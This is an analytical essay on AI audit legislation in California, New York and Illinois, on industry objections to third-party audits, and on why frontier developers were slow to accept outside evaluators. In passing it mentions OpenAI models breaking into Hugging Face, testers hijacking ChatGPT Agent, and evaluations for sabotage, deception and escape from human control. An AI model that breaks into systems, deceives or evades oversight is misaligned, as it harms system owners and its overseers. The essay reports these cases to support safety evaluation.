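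The audit's removal has two weaknesses as evidence of the opponents' motives. The committee does not name the opponents who wanted it removed or give their reasons. Legislators also cut or softened about a dozen items in all, including the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's supporters may have given up the audit to save the rest, especially since the governor had vetoed the previous bill.

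The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) still wanted changes to SB 53 after the audit requirement was removed. The bill now required large developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The office had to restrict access to staff who needed the information, and the public had no right to see it. In a joint letter, the associations objected that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries anyway, and asked for "ironclad safeguards".

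That request fits a sincere fear, because hackers do break into government systems. The associations' complaint about redactions is harder to defend. They didn't want developers to have to justify removing trade secrets from published documents, and preferred a rule that didn't require developers to disclose such information at all. Justifying a redaction in general terms reveals very little, but it makes a false claim of secrecy easier to spot.

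They also quoted the governor's experts selectively. They asked legislators to follow the experts' advice about small developers and about disclosing vulnerabilities. The experts had also recommended outside assessment, which had just been removed from the bill, but the letter as the committee printed it contains no request to restore it.

### How New York's audit clause disappeared

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, is often cited as a case in which industry pressure defeated an audit requirement. Published accounts disagree about what happened:

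- NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement, which was "quietly stripped" after negotiations with heavy industry influence.
- Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law.
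- The California committee wrote in July 2025 that the RAISE Act required independent audits.

The texts of the bill contradict all three. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced on March 5, 2025, required an annual independent audit. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, and the developer would have published the report with redactions. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates the final print of the Senate's version to June 9 and its passage to June 12. The text that the Assembly passed that day contains no audit requirement, so the legislature never passed one.

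Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after securing a promise of amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not require audits either. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but a developer could meet the reporting requirement by stating that none were involved.

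The audit clause was therefore removed from New York's bill between March and June 2025, before the governor's negotiations. Companies may have lobbied for its removal, but the bill texts don't record who asked for it or why, so the removal is not evidence that any particular developer argued in bad faith.

### The letters against the Illinois bill

Illinois kept the audit clause in SB 315, which passed easily with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trade associations objected to the audit in writing, so their reasons are easier to examine than those in New York.

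The Consumer Technology Association (2026) wrote to the bill's Senate sponsor on May 22. NetChoice, an association that campaigns against many internet regulations, submitted its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) on May 26. After the bill passed, NetChoice asked the governor to veto it or at least remove the audit, in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026). CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) followed on June 5.

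| Ground | NetChoice | CCIA | Consumer Technology Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised |
| Trade secrets or hazardous information | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised |
| Cost | Compliance takes money from AI and safety research | Significant burden, with no figure | Companies risk penalties if they can't find an auditor |
| Missing auditors and standards | Leading ground | Leading ground | Main objection to the audit, after a complaint about legislative haste |
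| Delay or lost competitiveness | Developers elsewhere avoid the cost, so investment and staff will leave | The audit could hinder innovation | The bill could weaken Illinois as a technology hub |

The associations' main objection is that qualified auditors and accepted standards don't exist. None of them claimed that the audit would expose weights or secrets, or delay a model's release.

The associations' silence about secrecy could have an innocent explanation. The Illinois audit deals mostly with documents, and developers can restrict how the auditor handles them. If that removes the danger, an honest opponent would stop mentioning it. But the associations still opposed the audit, and CCIA, which had stressed secrecy in California only nine months earlier, now opposed a different bill with a different main argument. A self-serving objector would do this, but so would an association that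 sincerely finds different faults in different bills. Lobbyists also choose the arguments most likely to persuade, so a two-page letter isn't a full list of their concerns.

NetChoice and CCIA both wrote in their letters that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, and both listed the same missing certification standards, licences and oversight in nearly the same words. The shared wording shows that they coordinated or copied, so their agreement adds little to the evidence about auditors.

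Some of NetChoice's arguments don't match what the bill says. It warned that startups would suffer more than large companies, but nearly all startups fall below the revenue threshold for the audit. It also said the bill gave no standard for what an audit should assess, although auditors are to check whether the company has followed its own published framework. The Consumer Technology Association, which publishes a scorecard ranking states on innovation, put pressure on the senator by saying that passing SB 315 would probably lower Illinois' ranking.

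None of the letters names a member company. CCIA describes its members as a broad range of communications and technology firms that employ more than 1.6 million people. The Consumer Technology Association has more than 1,200 member companies, 80% of which are small or early-stage and probably far too small to need the audit. NetChoice says its views do not necessarily represent those of its members. The letters therefore can't establish what Google, Meta or any other developer thinks.

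### Whether auditors and standards would end the opposition

The obvious remedy for an objection about missing auditors is to create them first. NetChoice proposed something similar in its testimony, asking Illinois either to remove the audit clause or to study whether auditors and standards could exist and require audits only once they did. CCIA likewise asked Illinois to find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and whether the state should license them. It pointed to Virginia, which had ordered a study of those questions.

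These requests are reasonable, and they commit the associations to a position that others can test. If the state answers the questions and the associations then find new reasons to oppose audits, their original objection was self-serving.

The response to California's SB 813 is a discouraging sign. The bill's certification scheme should help to create the missing profession, yet the trade association BSA called the bill premature and welcomed the removal of its plan for minimum safety standards. BSA may think that a state is the wrong body to write such standards. But opponents who cite the lack of standards and resist each attempt to produce some should say who ought to write them.

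The New York bill on the Smith Moses page could be a clearer test of good faith. Gounardes introduced it in May 2026 to add annual outside verification to the RAISE Act. A state office would write rules by July 2028 for accrediting verifiers, preventing conflicts of interest, setting the level of access and protecting trade secrets. From 2029 developers could hire only accredited verifiers. An association that objected only to the lack of accreditation should support the bill's requirements from that date. It could still fairly object to the earlier period, when developers would have to hire unaccredited verifiers.

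### What companies tell lawmakers and the public

OpenAI and Anthropic pass this test on SB 315. Both openly supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. That matches OpenAI's public preference for consistent rules.

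Anthropic's record in California is less consistent. Its letter supporting SB 53 praised the principle of "trust but verify" and said the bill put it into practice through disclosure requirements. Until a few days earlier, the bill had also required an independent audit. The remaining provisions required developers to publish their plans and results and penalized false statements, but did not assign any outsider to check what developers published. Anthropic may have preferred a weaker bill to none. It supported audits in Illinois the following year, so its position seems to have changed over time rather than from one audience to another.

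There is less evidence about other developers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits* reproduces a news report that Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer questions about SB 315. In September all three signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Not replying to a journalist isn't opposition, and a company can sincerely support voluntary audits while opposing compulsory ones. But a company can also praise outside scrutiny in public while an association it belongs to lobbies against it, which leaves the company's sincerity in doubt unless it says that it disagrees with the association.

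Developers also tell the public that they already test their models carefully. The California committee argued against the opponents of SB 1047 that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If those claims are true, recording the tests for an auditor should add fairly little work, so enormous extra work would mean the claims were probably exaggerated. This argument applies to assessments a company has promised, not to new tests a law might add.

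Gounardes' bill would require part of this comparison every year. The verifier would report whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether the developer's statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary.

### The motives of those who support audits

Supporters of outside verification can be self-serving too. The usual suspicion is that large developers favour audits because small rivals can't afford them. NetChoice hints at this when it says that established companies can absorb the burden more easily.

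The Illinois revenue threshold makes burdening smaller companies an unlikely motive. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue from a company at the threshold, compared with 0.005% from one with $20 billion. In its SB 53 letter, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which would be odd if it wanted to burden them. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA objected to the exemption because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can also build risky models.

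The suspicion is more plausible when it concerns large rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so an audit would disrupt them less than it would disrupt a competitor that had done neither. That would give them an advantage, but only because the competitor had neglected safety work that the public has good reason to want.

Developers may also have wanted uniform rules. CNHI reports that lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. One modest rule in three large states could save developers from dozens of stricter or conflicting ones. That explains why they might support a copy of the California law, but not why they accepted the audit.

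The companies may have accepted this audit because it requires so little of them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything it promised in its framework and still release something risky. The NYU center adds that some frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. Supporting this audit is therefore only weak evidence that a company would accept a deeper one. Anthropic has given stronger evidence by letting METR's evaluators into its offices.

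An audit might also help a developer in court. The California experts thought that companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by using third-party verification to show that they followed best practices. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds as the state considered liability for catastrophes caused by AI. If courts treated a clean audit as proof of care, a company would have good reason to want a lenient one.

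Would-be auditors have the most obvious interest, since a law that requires audits gives them customers. Such interests are a reason to check both auditors' claims about how much audits achieve and developers' claims about how much they cost. Wanting customers also gives auditors an incentive to please the companies that choose and pay them. The New York bill addresses this by forbidding payment that depends on the result and allowing the state to temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers.

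## Which objections explain the slow uptake since 2020

A developer can sincerely hold an objection that has little effect on its decisions. For example, it might worry about theft but turn down an audit mainly because no customer has asked for one. Explanations for the slow uptake differ in which checks they imply developers would accept and when, so the record since 2020 can help to distinguish between them.

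### What developers have accepted

Third-party auditing was the first of ten mechanisms recommended in 2020, but outside testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities began only in 2023. In the first half of that year METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. METR later said it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

These tests did not become routine. In spring 2024 METR had no standing arrangement with any developer, and it had to correct a common belief that it officially oversaw developers. Google let outside groups prompt an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks with the safety filters turned down, though some testers worked only one to three days a week.

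In August 2024 the US government's AI institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access the following year. From May 2025 the British institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts, and the two teams met about once a week. The American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. By combining them with a way to hijack the agent, it succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, and METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

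In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared current practice with what they thought frontier AI needed. Most evaluators still had only the access that any customer has. Tests were one-off, rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and took place under confidential contracts that differed each time. Even the deepest pilots they knew of involved only testing through an interface, some internal documents, models without safety training, access to chains of thought, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. They wanted every frontier developer to accept continuous checks by outsiders with access similar to that of a trusted engineer.

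Access widened quickly during 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as participants in the risk study that METR published in May. A METR tester worked inside Anthropic for that study. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. The same month Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

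OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to escape human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

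OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot and that this may prevent a firm conclusion.

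Uptake was therefore slow for about five years and then fast for a few months. A good explanation has to account for both periods.

| If this were the main cause | Developers would probably have |
|---|---|
| Fear of leaks | Quickly accepted checks that reveal nothing, and deeper ones once they could protect their secrets |
| Cost | Started with cheap checks, with the richest companies leading |
| Competition | Accepted checks that cause no delay, and waited for rivals or a common rule before accepting the rest |
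| Weak demand | Done little until a law, customers or the public pressed them, then moved quickly |
| Missing standards | Waited until evaluators agreed on how to do the work |
| Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity | Accepted private findings more readily than public ones |

### Whether fear of leaks held developers back

A developer can name its outside evaluators and say how long they had to do their work without revealing anything useful to a thief or competitor. If leaks were the main worry, developers should have started reporting these details routinely years ago. Brundage and colleagues found such reporting sparse and inconsistent, and noted that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. They accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but think this falls far short of explaining the gaps.

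Evaluators also faced obstacles that had little to do with secrecy. Some developers changed a model without warning during an evaluation, which could make the earlier results useless and had no security or secrecy benefit. Others set very low limits on how many questions an evaluator could ask, though such limits can make it harder to copy a model from its answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also widened access in 2026 without waiting for new technology to protect their secrets, such as enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs that work on their largest models. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment and work in its offices, which was already possible in 2020. OpenAI also uses a secure environment on its own premises. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI's assessors see source code and training data, which a competitor would value highly,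 where their work requires it.

Developers could reply that the benefit of outside checks grew because models became more dangerous, while the risk of a leak stayed the same. That is plausible, and it would mean that they had taken the risk seriously all along. But the growing benefit, rather than the risk of leaks, would then explain when they changed their minds.

Fear of leaks better explains the terms of access. Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and gives this as a reason to let evaluators in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

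### Whether cost or competition did

Google and Meta were much richer than OpenAI or Anthropic when outside testing began, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the known cases of deep access. This is only weak evidence against cost as the main cause of the slow uptake, because two developers picked at random from five (these four and xAI) would include neither Google nor Meta 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4).

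Developers first accepted short tests through an existing interface. These tests are cheap, reveal the least and delay a release the least, so the order in which developers accepted different checks fits the cost objection no better than the others. Fees are an unlikely obstacle because some evaluators charge nothing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline payment.

Staff time is a more plausible obstacle than money. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the British institute and adjusted them as the tests went on. Even a rich company may have only a few people who can do this work. The shortage probably delayed some deep tests, but it can't explain why developers left out the names of evaluators who had already finished their work.

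Competition explains the timing better. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to posts by the leaders of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft calling for embedded evaluators. The posts' ID numbers on X, which record publication time, show that all five appeared within about 30 hours on September 12 and 13, 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company's discussions with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks.

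Developers accepted some deep checks without their rivals doing the same, such as METR's review of the sabotage report and the British institute's work at OpenAI, which was an ongoing collaboration not tied to a single launch. The two-developer game predicts this, since a company loses little by accepting a check that doesn't delay its products. Competition can also explain why evaluators got so little time before a release.

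However, several companies may act together because they face the same pressure, even if none is afraid of falling behind. The September posts came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Many developers had also made a joint pledge at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found that they had kept it unevenly. If each had been waiting only for the others to promise, they should have kept the pledge more fully.

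### The safe harbour for independent researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to protect independent researchers who test products already on sale. This proposal is more useful than most for telling the explanations apart, because it exposes no internals, costs little and delays nothing.

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help to write malicious software has to try to get past its safeguards, which the company's terms of service may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. Under a safe harbour, the company promises to do neither if the researcher works in good faith and follows published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw responsibly and not misusing what they find. Brundage and colleagues support the idea but say it should not give blanket immunity. In a dispute, researchers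 would have to show that they had met the conditions.

Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, and the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute such research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for the same protection in AI. Longpre and colleagues examined seven leading developers and found that none offered it in full.

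Fear of leaking weights or trade secrets can't explain the slow uptake, because the researchers would see only what any customer sees. Worries about competition can't explain it either, since the product is already on sale. The cost is mostly some lawyers' time and staff to handle the reports.

Developers have one serious objection to a safe harbour. A criminal caught seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and published methods of bypassing safeguards could help other criminals. The rules can require researchers to report dangerous methods privately before publishing them, but the company still has to decide quickly whether to block a suspicious user. This objection could justify leaving biological weapons out of the safe harbour, or requiring researchers to register before studying them, but it is a weak reason to refuse protection to someone who tests a chatbot for political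 bias.

Companies had made some progress by 2026. In January HackerOne (2026), a platform through which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*). They also promise to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

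CyberScoop adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects members of its testing network from applicants, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but asks to coordinate the timing.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying members of the public for reports of certain safety problems. For example, it accepts reports of attacks that use planted text to hijack an AI agent, if they work at least half the time. The scheme excludes jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI studies those in occasional private programmes that researchers must apply to join. The scheme covers only part of what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

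The Stanford brief attributes developers' reluctance to "fear of exposing flaws in their products", and *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate such flaws. Both texts come from supporters of the proposal who would benefit from its protection, and neither documents the companies' reasoning.

OpenAI's payments also show that it wants to know about some flaws. It seems to prefer choosing the subject or the researchers and hearing about the problem first. That pattern fits both a fear of bad publicity and a wish to fix flaws before criminals learn of them. A safe harbour that required private notice would satisfy only the wish to fix flaws first, because the public would still learn of them eventually.

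### Reasons developers seldom give

Until recently, almost nobody required outside verification. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years: "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". Europe's Code of Practice dates from July 2025, and the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028.

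Customers could create demand for audits by refusing to buy unaudited models, and insurers could do so by making an audit a condition of cover. Brundage suggested that shareholders might also sue a listed company that had an accident without having hired auditors. But some developers sell little or nothing to businesses, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners, so Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets alone will be enough. They recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

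When customers put little value on an outside check, even a small objection can be enough for a developer to refuse it. The developer would lose by accepting the check even if nothing leaked and no rival gained, so a busy manager could turn down an evaluator to save a few days of staff time.

This explanation also fits the change in 2026. After the summer's incidents, developers had to answer to governments and the public, and two months later their leaders were calling for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The incident therefore increased demand specifically for deeper access.

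Other industries have followed a similar course. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after a poisonous drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was partly an exception. Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders supported a 1926 aircraft safety law because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without one. AI developers have sold their products to a huge number of people without such a law, so they have had less reason to ask for one.

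Government pressure can also reduce access. The British institute briefly lost early access to new American models in September 2026 because of a White House request rather than any of the developers' objections. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

The lack of standards was a real difficulty in 2024, when nobody had a tested method for auditing a frontier developer and METR did not claim it could do it. But METR's staff thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own expertise or capacity. The order of events in September 2026 also suggests that developers were not waiting for standards, because they promised deep access before the rules came out. The open letter on minimum conditions appeared six days after the first pledges,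 and OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on September 22 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Missing standards help explain why the promises turned out so differently. There is no agreed definition of "employee-level access", so OpenAI could offer much less than its critics expected. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that placing evaluators inside companies might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes continuing doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

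A damaging finding can also lead to a lawsuit. If an auditor reports that a filter fails and the company releases the model anyway, someone harmed as a result could use the report to show that the company knew. A company that never commissioned the audit could more easily say that it hadn't known, so avoiding audits may reduce legal risk unless courts also penalise companies for failing to check. Developers rarely discuss this risk in public, so there is little direct evidence that it has influenced them.

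There is better evidence that developers want control over what outsiders publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from their work. They also treat what an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but a company with this power could also block an embarrassing result.

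The 2026 terms limit this power. According to the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company that mainly wanted to hide bad news would have little reason to agree to these terms.

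### How far the evidence separates the causes

Most of the evidence comes from two companies that have watched and copied each other. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators, for example, was a response to Anthropic's. Treating the two companies as independent tests of an explanation would therefore overstate the evidence. The July incidents increased public demand, made refusal look worse and gave rivals a reason to talk, so the pledges that followed fit all three explanations.

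The slow progress of the safe harbour is more informative, because it began before the incidents and the proposal doesn't involve weights, trade secrets or delay. It shows that developers sometimes hold back even when their main objections don't apply. But the safe harbour is only one proposal, and the risk of misuse gives developers a good reason to be cautious about it.

Cost, at least in the sense of fees, is the weakest explanation among the developers' own objections. Fear of leaks and competition probably limited how deep evaluators' access went and how long they had, but it doesn't explain why cheap and harmless measures also spread slowly. Weak demand fits both the slow years and the sudden change. A wish to control bad news fits the contracts and OpenAI's preference for private programmes, though we can't tell from the evidence how much it contributed to the slow uptake.

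The next few years may make it easier to tell these causes apart. If OpenAI widens its assessors' access after several months without a leak, its caution about secrets was probably sincere. If the access stays narrow even though nothing has leaked, a wish for control becomes a more likely explanation. If large customers or insurers start to ask for a safe harbour and developers quickly provide one, the main obstacle was probably that so few people with money to spend had asked.
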